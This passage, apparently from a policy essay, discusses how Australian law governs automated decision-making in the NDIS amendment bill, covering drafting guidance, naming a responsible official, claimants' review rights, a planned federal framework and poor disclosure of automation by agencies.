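The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. In August, after hearing from disabled people, families and advocates, the government set out further changes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The government presents the whole bill as a way to protect the scheme for future generations. That argument is about keeping the scheme affordable and does not explain why software should exercise discretion over a particular person.

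*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, advises that a system needs express authority to make decisions under a statute. If those decisions involve discretion or evaluation, agencies should seek further advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will check whether the software could fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that need individual consideration. The note is guidance for agencies and does not state official policy.

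The note also calls for the law to name a responsible person by title, such as the head of the department. The law then usually treats the software's decision as that person's own. A claimant then knows whom to hold responsible, but the named official will probably never see her file. The law may also let an official replace the software's decision with a different one. The note advises drafters to consider whether a claimant can appeal against the new decision, but it does not specify when an official should make one. For the cleaner, those conditions matter most, because the power helps her only if unusual income is a permitted ground for using it.

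In July 2026 the federal government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework to make automated decisions across its agencies fair, accurate and transparent. The Robodebt Royal Commission had called for consistent legislation three years earlier, and public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The disability bill reached parliament before the framework existed, so its drafters had no general standard to meet.

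The framework will have to begin with disclosure. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they used automation, and none of those four explained clearly how. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. A claimant may have a right to ask an official to review an automated decision, but she is unlikely to use it if she assumes that an official made the decision.
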